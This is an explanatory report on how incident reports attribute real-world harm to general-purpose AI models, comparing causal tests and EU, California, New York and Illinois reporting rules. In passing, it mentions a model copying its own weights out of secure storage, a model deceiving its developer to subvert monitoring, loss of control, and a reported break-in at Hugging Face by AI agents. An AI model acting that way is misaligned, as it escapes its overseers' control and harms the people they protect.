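# Attributing Real-World Harm to a General-Purpose AI Model in Incident Reporting

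## What an incident report needs to say about cause

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering medical questions, and companies build it into many different products. The best-known examples are the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have passed rules requiring the companies behind the most capable models to report certain grave harms and dangerous failures to a public authority. These reports are called incident reports. Before filing one, someone has to decide whether the model contributed to the harm, and often nobody can be sure.

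This is difficult partly because models reach people in different ways. The provider, the company that develops a model and makes it available, may run its own app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or another company may put the model inside its own service. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, gives the example of an insurer whose customer-service chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system in its own work or service, and its customers are the users. Some providers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The provider has no logs of conversations on those machines because they never pass through its own computers.

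Knowledge of a harm tends to be split among several parties. OpenAI may hold the text that went in and out of the insurer's chatbot, the insurer knows what its staff did next, and only the customer knows what happened at home. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts users, victims, employees and outside organisations among the possible reporters, alongside companies and governments. To show why this breadth matters, it cites the US database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, where air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that other people had already filed. Automatic monitoring does not remove the need for human reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not monitoring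 software, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were faults in a running service, which software should detect more easily than an injury in someone's home.

### What the reports are for

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on high-risk AI systems gives four aims for reporting: early warning of harmful patterns, accountability for providers, timely corrective action by the authorities, and transparency. High-risk systems are those in sensitive uses such as hiring, and are a separate category from general-purpose models.

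Wei and Heim divide the aims of reporting into safety learning and accountability, and point out that few systems achieve both, because people do not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Aviation chose learning, and under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, accident investigators work only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. The Commission's draft does not separate the two aims as cleanly, and a provider's lawyers will probably read every sentence about cause in a report as a possible admission.

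An incident report needs a weaker causal finding than a court judgment does. A court that gets causation wrong can take money or liberty from the wrong person. A company that reports an incident by mistake wastes some of its own and the regulator's staff time, while one that wrongly stays silent may leave the same fault in place for the next user. A report also usually comes before the investigation that could settle the cause, and deadlines leave little time to investigate first. Sidhu and colleagues note that EU law gives providers of high-risk systems ten days to report a death. A single doubtful report is weak evidence, but forty that describe the same kind of answer and the same kind of injury give a regulator good reason to investigate.

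*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) argues that uncertainty about cause should not deter reporting, since it has not stopped reporting in aviation or cybersecurity.

A weak finding is still a finding, though. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025. If only one in a thousand of them dies in a year, from any cause at all, that makes more than 2,000 deaths a day among people who had recently used the product. A company that reported every one would bury the few that matter. (How strong the link should be before a company must file is a separate problem, and a hard one.)

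### Four questions

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a chatbot whether she can stop taking her blood-thinning tablets during a two-week holiday. The answer on her screen is yes. She stops, and nine days later she has a stroke. An investigator could ask four different questions about the case, and people who argue about AI incidents often switch between them without noticing.

1. Involvement: did anyone use a model in the events that came before the harm, and which model?
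2. Contribution: did the model's output help to bring the harm about?
3. Explanation: why did the model produce that output?
4. Blame: who, if anyone, should answer for it?

The chat history on the woman's phone is probably enough to establish involvement but not contribution, which depends on whether she would have stopped the tablets anyway and whether the tablets would have prevented the stroke. The investigator has to look inside the product for an explanation. The model may have learned something false in training, the deployer may have instructed it to keep answers short and cheerful, or the woman may have left her heart condition out of the question. Blame depends on duties, warnings and what each party could have foreseen.

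Whether a model failed and whether it contributed to the harm are separate questions. If the woman never read the reply, the model failed badly but contributed nothing to the harm. A model can also contribute to a harm while working exactly as its provider intended. Hoffmann, who studied cases in a public database, found six mechanisms by which AI leads to harm, and only one is a failure of the AI itself. Three involve someone who means harm: a developer who builds a system to cause it, a user who misuses an ordinary system, or an attacker who breaks into one. The other two are failures by the people supervising a system and what Hoffmann calls integration harm, where a working system does damage because someone put it in the wrong setting.

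Outsiders often cannot explain why an incident happened. Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failure. In 48 others, the public record did not show whether somebody had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) attributes the difficulty to gaps in public databases, which contain no activity logs, system details, or information about the tools the system could use.

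A first report has to establish that the model was involved and give a provisional view on whether it contributed to the harm. The explanation can follow once somebody has pulled the logs, and blame is better left out. Paeth and colleagues describe a database classification scheme with a practice that seems worth copying. Annotators mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential", so that a later reader can see which causes were guesses and confirm or remove them.

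### Counterfactuals, and three hard kinds of case

Claiming that the chatbot's answer contributed to the stroke means comparing what happened with what would have happened if that answer had been different. The second half of that comparison is a counterfactual, which nobody can observe directly. Paeth and colleagues call causation in AI incidents "inherently counterfactual" and accept that sometimes even a developer with full access to the system cannot determine it. Lawyers, statisticians and drug-safety experts have each built formal tests on counterfactuals. These are especially hard to apply in three kinds of case.

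In the stroke case, the user made her own decision after reading the output, so the investigator has to guess what she would otherwise have chosen. This is difficult because people are unreliable even about their own choices. A message to her sister the day before, complaining about the tablets, would suggest that she had already made up her mind. The result also depends on what the investigator compares the chatbot with. Without a chatbot, she might have found the same bad advice on a web forum, but if the chatbot had told her to ask her pharmacist first, she might have done so. Both comparisons are legitimate, and they can give opposite results on the same facts. For a regulator deciding whether to make the provider change the answer, the comparison with a better answer seems more useful.

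Suppose that a man who speaks no Danish uses a model to write letters in the name of a Danish bank, and forty pensioners send him money. The model made the fraud easier, but he would probably have attempted it anyway. He would have used a translation website and sent clumsier letters, and perhaps twenty-five people would have paid. The model was involved in all forty losses, but on these numbers only fifteen would not have happened without it. If he had a bilingual friend willing to help, the model may have made no difference. Researchers call this gap uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with the best alternative they would otherwise have used.

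Other harms can be seen only in totals. Suppose a popular chatbot gives slightly too reassuring answers about stomach pain, and over a year 230 of its users arrive at hospital with a burst appendix, compared with the 200 expected from past rates. If nothing else changed, the answers account for about thirty of these cases, but no doctor can tell which thirty. With no other information about a patient, the chance that a better answer would have helped them is 30 in 230, or about 13%. An investigator who asked of each case whether the chatbot probably made the difference would therefore answer no all 230 times and miss the thirty. The counterfactual has to be about the rate, meaning how many cases there would have been if the chatbot had given better answers.

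Providers may not detect this last sort of harm. Sidhu and colleagues warn that when effects are diffuse, detection can depend entirely on reports from the people affected, none of whom has reason to suspect that they are part of a pattern. They also list as an unsolved question whether to count such harm as one incident or many.

### What a database entry is worth

Anyone looking for precedents will soon reach two public collections, and both use causal words loosely.

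The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit archive that had indexed more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Its editors work mostly from news reports and record an event when someone alleges harm or near harm and an AI system is "implicated". *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that an implicated system must have played an important role in the chain of events but need not be the sole or dominant cause. To check this, editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system.

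That is a low bar, which is sensible for an archive. All forty of the Danish losses would meet it, because a loss caused by a clumsier letter would arguably not have happened in the same way, and the guide expressly covers fraud with a tool that worked as designed. The fraudster might then appear in the record as the "deployer", because the database uses that word for attackers too. The burst appendixes would be filed as an "issue", the database's label for hazards, because editors classify a bare statistical disparity that way until someone can identify the underlying events. Paeth and colleagues described a more inclusive practice in 2024, when the database indexed some harms to society at large, such as YouTube's alleged recommendation of election-fraud videos to the viewers most likely to believe them.

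Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that an entry's title summarises what the sources support and is not a finding of legal liability or technical causation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the research centre at Georgetown University where Hoffmann works, uses a stricter definition. It counts something as AI harm only if an identifiable party suffered a harm that an investigator can link directly to the behaviour of an AI system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show how this definition changes the count of incidents that the centre's annotators have reviewed. The number falls from 15 to 6 in education, from 15 to 7 in health and social work, and from 16 to 14 in law enforcement, though some incidents may drop out for reasons other than a missing link to an AI system.

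The other collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models read about 1,000 news events a day and pick out the incidents and hazards. The monitor's definition sounds like a causal test, because it covers events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, but the OECD does not verify the stories. A tracker run by MIT is further removed from the events, because it uses a language model to list "possible causes" from the AI Incident Database's reports.

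Mengesha and colleagues searched for US cases linking chatbots to suicide and self-harm. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025. Many were duplicates, and the OECD warns that articles appearing more than four days after an event are likely to become separate entries. Others were composite stories about chatbots in general. After excluding both, three individual cases remained. In the AI Incident Database, twelve matches for the same year carried an estimated harm count of between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all of it from two composite entries. One of those entries relied on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, not how many were harmed by a chatbot.

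Rising totals are no more reliable as evidence. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use ends in harm. An investigator can still learn a good deal by using these archives as an index to find similar events, then reading the court filings and company disclosures behind them.

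## Reading the causal wording of the reporting rules

An archive's editors can choose their own standard for a causal link, but a company deciding whether to file a report has to use the legal standard, and laws differ widely. A death that a provider must report to the European Commission within ten days may not count as an incident in California. Four points settle most cases: what link the rule requires between the model and the harm, which harms count, who has to report, and by when.

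### A European definition written for systems

The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that governs AI in all member states, defines a serious incident in Article 3(49). The term covers a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident with one, that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
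- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition has no minimum number of victims. One death is enough, and so is one stroke.

The words "AI system" in Article 3(49) cause difficulty for general-purpose models. A system is the finished product, such as ChatGPT or an insurer's chatbot, and the model is a component inside it. Article 55(1)(c) nevertheless puts a reporting duty on providers of models with "systemic risk". These are roughly the most capable models, whose failures could spread widely through the products built on them. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and where appropriate to national authorities. A provider could argue, with support from the text, that Article 3(49) covers only the insurer's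 chatbot. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the Commission notes the mismatch and refers model providers to its guidelines on their obligations and to a code of practice.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Providers who sign it get a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, although adherence is not conclusive proof. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues led the working groups behind the Code's safety chapter. Commitment 9 of that chapter covers serious incidents and avoids the problem of systems and models by changing what has to lead to the harm. Signatories must report when "the involvement of their model" led to it, directly or indirectly. They must also report when they establish such a causal relationship or "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that one exists.

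The Code does not define that last phrase. It probably means a suspicion that a sensible outsider would share after seeing the same evidence, which is well short of proof and seems to be less than "more likely than not". The woman who stopped her blood-thinning tablets on a chatbot's advice had a stroke nine days later. A provider with her chat history and a letter from the hospital would find it hard to deny a reasonable suspicion, even if it thought she might have stopped the tablets anyway.

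### Deadlines that run from involvement

The Code of Practice gives signatories a different period for each kind of harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment

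Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, so signatories to the Code have accepted an additional reporting duty. Under the Code, the theft of model weights is reportable even before anyone has used them to cause harm.

All four periods start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. Suppose police tell a provider on 1 June that a man who died had used its chatbot every day, and staff read his conversations on 9 June. If the conversations give them a reasonable suspicion, they have two days left to file. If they do not open the conversations until 14 June, they are already late, unless the Code's allowance for "exceptional circumstances" applies. The sensible practice is to start a short investigation at the first news of involvement, and to file an incomplete report if the investigation is not finished by the deadline.

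Providers cannot protect themselves by not looking for incidents, because signatories undertake to review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and the companies that build on their models how to report an incident.

The initial report contains seven items: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends that the authorities take. A root cause analysis and any related pattern from the provider's monitoring, such as data on near misses, can follow later. The root cause analysis describes the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. A provider that lacks some of this information records the gap in the report.

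Signatories thus report on involvement and contribution first and on explanation later. Blame does not appear among the nine items, and the Code's recitals include a statement that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. (How much comfort that gives a defence lawyer is another matter, since a recital in a voluntary code does not bind a court.)

The provider updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report covering all nine items is due within 60 days of resolution, which in the Code means the provider has taken corrective measures. The provider can combine several similar incidents within the reporting period into one report, which could help in a case like the burst appendixes, where it cannot tell which injuries to report.

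Providers do not have to file a separate report for a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have materialised but did not. The AI Office learns of a near miss only as background to a real incident or through the provider's wider risk assessment. In its draft guidance, the Commission also announces a reporting template for model providers. The template cannot change the legal test, so the nine items are still what providers need to prepare.

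### What the Commission means by "indirectly"

The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 interprets Article 73, the reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, and expressly excludes model providers. It is still relevant to them because it gives a detailed interpretation of "directly or indirectly", and it would be strange for the AI Office to read the same words very differently for models.

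The draft adopts a but-for test, under which an incident counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened "in its concrete form" without it. The quoted words limit the test to the particular harm that occurred. The woman in the stroke case might have had a stroke at eighty whatever she read on her phone, but she would not have had the one she had in the second week of a holiday.

Read strictly, the phrase covers a great deal. In the Danish fraud, perhaps twenty-five of the forty pensioners would have paid after clumsier letters too. But they would have answered a different letter, maybe on a different day and for a different sum, so one could say that the model caused all forty losses as they happened. The Commission probably does not intend this reading, because almost any involvement would then count as a cause.

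The draft then relaxes the test in brackets, requiring only that the harm was "reasonably likely" or "more probable" not to have occurred. It does not choose between these standards, though they differ. "More probable" means a chance above one half, while a lower chance could count as "reasonably likely".

Its examples of indirect harm are more helpful. A faulty image analysis leads a physician to the wrong diagnosis. A system classes a patient as low risk, and the doctor then misses a condition that would have been easy to spot. A bank refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score, and an employer considers only the applicants a biased screening tool has let through. In each case a person makes the final decision, and the causal link still holds. So an intervening act, meaning another person's decision between the output and the harm, does not automatically break the link.

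But all of these people relied in good faith on an incorrect output. The draft contains no example of someone who harms himself after a conversation, or of a criminal who gets exactly the help he wanted.

It does limit causation, which should cover only cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or in reasonably foreseeable misuse, and not incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use" or unexpected user errors. This limit is workable for a tool that ranks job applications, but it would exclude very little for a general-purpose model, because nearly every lawful use is intended and a provider that bans fraud in its terms of use has shown that it foresaw fraud. The Code of Practice has no equivalent limit. Its root cause item covers circumvented safeguards, which suggests that reports were expected to include deliberate misuse.

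Another problem is that the Act does not define "incident". The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and gives examples such as misclassifications, drops in accuracy and downtime. A model that writes flawless Danish for a fraudster has not deviated in performance. A provider of a high-risk system could therefore argue that harm from a working product falls outside Article 73. Model providers who have signed the Code would struggle to make this argument, since the Code requires only that the model's involvement led to the harm.

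The draft also explains how bad each harm must be. Serious harm to health includes a life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, and a psychological disease that impairs day-to-day functioning. For property damage, the main consideration is whether the owner can still use the property as intended, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. The 5% test fits a car better than a pensioner's savings, which have no purchase price, though the draft also lists the effect on people's livelihoods. Breaches of fundamental-rights law count only if they interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. The Commission added this threshold, as that part of Article 3(49) does not include the word "serious". Disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, for example when a substation has to be rebuilt. A provider that cannot yet tell whether the damage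 is irreversible should still file an initial report.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems normally have fifteen days to report a serious incident. They have ten days if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupts infrastructure or is also a "widespread infringement", meaning unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests across several member states. Deployers should tell the provider within 24 hours. Where another EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty, as for some systems in power and water supply, the AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law.

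Before relying on this, a provider should check whether the Commission has replaced the draft with a final version. The provider should also check the dates, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, includes a delay to the high-risk rules.

### California's four incidents

California went about it differently. The State of California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). They must report a "critical safety incident", and the law recognises four kinds:

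1. Someone gains access to the model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this "results in" death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of the model occurs, "causing" death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

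The fourth kind requires no harm. The first and third require only that one person suffer a bodily injury, however minor. The high numerical thresholds SB 53 is known for apply to the second kind and appear in the definition of catastrophic risk.

That definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer, by working on, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evades the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

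Most everyday harm is excluded at one of these steps. The stroke is excluded because it has one victim and involves none of the listed conduct. The Danish fraud is excluded because a man directed it from start to finish, and it would be excluded even if he had stolen $2 billion. The appendixes are excluded because they are not a single incident. Harm from a chatbot that encouraged a hundred users to harm themselves over a year would be excluded for the same reason, unless someone could show a loss of control, which seems hard to argue for a product answering its users in the ordinary way.

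SB 53 uses four causal expressions ("results in", "resulting from", "causing" and "materially contribute") and defines none of them. The first three look like ordinary words for causation, and a court might well apply the but-for test to them. "Materially contribute" seems weaker. Lawyers generally take it to mean playing a more than trivial part in a harm that also had other causes, so the model need not be the main cause, and perhaps need not even be a necessary one.

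The law's purpose supports a broad reading of the causal wording. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. A developer would undermine that aim if it withheld doubtful cases until it was sure its model had caused the harm.

The wording is less clear when a catastrophic risk materialises only in part. Suppose that a model gives expert help with a chemical weapon and the attack kills twelve people. There was a risk of more than 50 victims, and one could argue that the twelve deaths are harm "resulting from" that risk. The more natural reading, which a developer's lawyers would surely prefer, is that a risk defined by a number of victims has not materialised until that number is reached.

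### The exclusions

SB 53 excludes three things from the definition of catastrophic risk. All except lawful activity of the federal government raise a causal question.

The exclusion for public information applies when the public can find the information in a model's output elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". The other source cannot be a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. The statute therefore contains a counterfactual comparison, but it differs from uplift because it does not matter whether the attacker would have found the public source. A paper in an obscure journal could count if the public can access it. A developer cannot point to a rival's chatbot that gives the same answer, because that chatbot also runs on a foundation model.

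Much will depend on how "substantially similar form" is interpreted. If the facts behind an answer are scattered across thirty papers, and the model has picked out the right ones and put them in order, the form is arguably not similar. The exclusion also covers only information. A model that carries out steps itself, by running software or placing orders, does more than output information, and a developer would have trouble arguing that the exclusion covers that conduct.

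The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. It adds little to the definition, which already requires a material contribution. It will likely be used when a frontier model was one part of a larger program and some other part failed.

All three exclusions apply only to catastrophic risk and don't affect the first and third kinds of incident. A developer whose stolen weights led to an injury therefore could not rely on the exclusion for publicly available information.

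The developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The form covers the date, why the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of the model. Members of the public can use the same channel, but deployers have no duty to report.

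"Discovering" is an awkward word when the cause is uncertain. A developer that has a strong suspicion but has not finished investigating could claim that it has discovered nothing yet.

### New York and Illinois copy the definition and change the clock

New York's governor signed the original *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts that the governor then negotiated an amendment, which lawmakers introduced in January 2026. The codified act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text repeats California's four incidents, thresholds and exclusions almost word for word. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, and runs either from a determination that an incident has occurred or from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one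 has.

The second starting point, reasonable belief, will nearly always come before the first, since a company normally has grounds for believing something before it formally determines it. Reasonable belief probably requires somewhat more than the reasonable suspicion in the EU's Code. A more important difference is that the belief must cover the whole definition, including the 50 victims and the material contribution.

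The RAISE Act also does not count a fall in the value of shares as damage to property, so a drop in a company's share price after an AI-led cyberattack would not count toward the $1 billion threshold. The act does not prevent a large developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, from asserting that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm, so a developer can file a report and still dispute that its model was to blame.

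Illinois followed on 6 July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate engrossed has the same four incidents and 72-hour deadline, but the period runs from reasonable belief alone. Reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's. The duties on safety frameworks and outside audits start a year later, in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but the engrossed text sets no later date for incident reports.

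Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a common template that has effectively become a national standard. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats them together, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The common wording makes compliance easier for developers, but if one definition fails to cover an event, the other two do as well.

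GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) reports that California officials put the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents below the threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the same event. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18 November 2026) includes recommendations for wider incident reporting and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model, but the 2025 wording stands until the legislature changes it.

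### Federal instructions and the OECD definition

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's AI task force announced in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents "involving" their models. Read literally, this is an involvement trigger, which applies if a product was in use when something went wrong, whether or not it was the cause. The task force has put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process, and three federal agencies have published voluntary practices for handling incidents. All three state laws let a developer comply through an equivalent federal standard once state officials designate one, so a federal definition could eventually displace the state wording in practice.

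The OECD's definition of an AI incident creates no duty to report, but it influences the rules that do, and the Commission wants its own reporting to match the OECD's "wherever possible". The Commission's draft guidance quotes the full definition, which uses the phrase "directly or indirectly", as the AI Act does. It covers the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems, and either a single event or a "series of events". The OECD's definition of a serious incident lists nearly the same harms as the AI Act and adds serious harm to communities. The OECD calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard".

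This wording helps with general-purpose models because "use" clearly covers products that worked as designed, and "series of events" can cover harm that builds up across many conversations. However, "directly or indirectly" applies equally to a sole cause and a minor contributing factor. A regulator will want to know which applies, and a provider filing under the Code can explain this in its account of the chain of events.

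### The rules side by side

| Rule | Link required | Harm that counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code of Practice) | The model's involvement directly or indirectly led to the harm, or the provider suspects this with reasonable likelihood | One death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; infrastructure disruption; serious cybersecurity breach | Provider, to the AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of involvement |
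| EU, high-risk systems (Article 73, as read in the draft guidance) | Without the incident, the harm in its concrete form would not, or would probably not, have occurred | The four harms in Article 3(49) | Provider, to the national market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the incident |
| California | "Results in", "causing" or "materially contribute", depending on the kind of incident | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage; any bodily injury after loss of control or tampering with weights; certain deception without harm | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
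| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California; falls in share value do not count | Frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Frontier developer, to the emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
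| OECD definition | Development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to the harm | Close to the EU's list, plus harm to communities | Nobody has a duty | None |

An invented case shows how much these rules can differ. On Saturday 27 February 2027, a man releases a toxic gas in a cinema in Ghent. Three people die and 44 are seriously injured, and the police arrest him at the scene. On Monday 1 March, they ask an American provider for his chat history. The provider has signed the Code, its model is above the 10^26 threshold, and it sells access in all three states. By Thursday, its staff have read the conversations. The man had begun with a method from an old web forum that would not have worked, and the model found and corrected the mistake. On Tuesday 9 March, doctors find serious injuries in six more people from the cinema, which brings the total number of dead and seriously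 injured to 53.

Under the EU's Code, the initial report is due by 11 March, because people had died and the provider knew on 1 March that its model was involved. The conversations are more than enough to support the suspicion the Code requires. The provider must report even though the man himself decided to attack. The result would be the same if the AI Office borrowed the test from the draft guidance, because there would have been no gas without the correction. Article 73 itself does not apply, assuming that the chatbot is not a high-risk system. The event fits the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident from the first evening, and an archive could list it by Sunday.

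The provider does not have to report in any of the three states on 4 March, however damning the conversations are, because there are 47 victims and the definition requires more than 50. Even if the man had escaped with a second canister, the 24-hour duty to warn the authorities would not strictly have applied, although no sensible adviser would tell a company to wait. The new diagnoses on 9 March bring the number of victims above 50. If the rest of the definition fits, the provider must report to New York and Illinois by 12 March and to California by 24 March.

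Correcting one mistake may or may not amount to "expert-level assistance". The correction was probably a material contribution, since the attack would have failed without it. The exclusion for public information is harder to judge. The forum post does not help the provider, because it contained the mistake. A chemistry textbook with the correct method might help, even if the man had never opened it. But the provider would have to show that the textbook page and the answer to his particular question are substantially similar in form.

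## Choosing a test of causation

Causation was easy to establish in the cinema case because the attack would have failed if the model had not corrected the attacker's method. It is harder to establish when the user had other ways to get the same result. In such cases, the tests that lawyers and statisticians use lead to different conclusions, and most of the reporting rules do not specify a test.

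The Danish fraud illustrates the differences. In the earlier version, the man's only fallback to the model that wrote the letters, model A, was a clumsier letter. Suppose now that he had three fallbacks, each good enough to persuade all forty pensioners. He could have used model B, from another company; found a genuine letter from the bank with a search engine and changed the account number; or spent an extra hour correcting the output of a translation website. He used only model A.

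### But-for, and the model with a substitute

Under the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test in the tort (civil wrongs) and criminal law of English-speaking countries. It works well when the harm could have come about in only one way.

In the fraud, if model A had not been available, the man would have used model B and the forty pensioners would still have lost their money, so model A is not a but-for cause. If he had started with model B, the same reasoning would have ruled out model B, because model A was available. Under this test, no model with a good enough substitute counts as a cause, so the more good models there are on the market, the fewer harms investigators will attribute to any of them.

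Philosophers use the term preemption for this pattern, in which one process produces the harm and so prevents a backup process from running. The standard legal example is a house that burns down shortly before a second fire reaches the site. The house would have burned anyway, so neither fire counts as the cause under a strict but-for test. Courts reject that result and, according to the encyclopedia, hold only the person behind the first fire liable.

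One possible repair is to remove all the alternatives together. German criminal lawyers have such a rule, the "formula of alternatives", under which two conditions are each a cause if removing either one alone would not have prevented the harm but removing both would have. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that the rule cannot distinguish a condition that did the damage from one that was only available as a backup. If only the two models existed, the rule would make model B a cause of losses to which it contributed nothing. In the fraud as described, it would not even count model A as a cause, because the harm would still have occurred with the search engine and the extra hour.

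But-for causation can also be hard to prove. The encyclopedia cites an American case in which a sailor drowned and his ship had no life preserver to throw him. Nobody could know whether a crewmate would have thought to use one and thrown it in time and far enough. An investigator faces the same difficulty when a chatbot should have told a user to call a pharmacist but didn't.

The test also counts coincidences as causes. Suppose a chatbot's long answer makes a user leave home ten minutes late, and a falling tree hits his car. He would have been somewhere else without the long answer, but no sensible provider would report the accident. Courts usually avoid this result by refusing to call an act a cause if it did not make the harm more likely.

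### What "in its concrete form" does to the answer

The Commission's phrase "in its concrete form" is similar to the test in the commentary to the US Model Penal Code, which is whether the harm would have happened where, when and in the manner that it did. Under this test, model A becomes a cause even though the facts of the case haven't changed, because model B's letters, like the clumsier ones, would have been different from model A's.

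Wright and Puppe think this is circular. An investigator who already believes that a condition mattered includes it in the description of the harm, then finds that the harm as described could not have occurred without it. They point out that the same method can make anything a cause, including the hat the victim was wearing. If the loss is described as "a payment made after reading a letter in Times New Roman", the typeface becomes a cause of the fraud.

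One proposed solution is to describe the injury as the law defines it and to use the time and place only to identify which event is meant. For a pensioner, the injury is the loss of her savings. That seems right, but a substitute for model A would have led to the same loss, so model A is again not a cause under the but-for test.

Some courts also consider timing, and count something as a cause only if it made the harm happen sooner. This makes sense for deaths, since everyone dies eventually. But the test fails when the actual cause took longer to produce the harm than a backup cause would have. In Wright and Puppe's example, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's canteen. A second enemy, unaware of the poison, empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst, possibly later than the poison would have killed him. Emptying the canteen caused his death even if it also delayed it.

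### The NESS test

The legal scholars H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a weaker kind of necessity in 1959. Richard Wright developed it in the 1980s and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under the definition in Wright's *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), a condition contributed to a harm if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm and would not have been sufficient without it.

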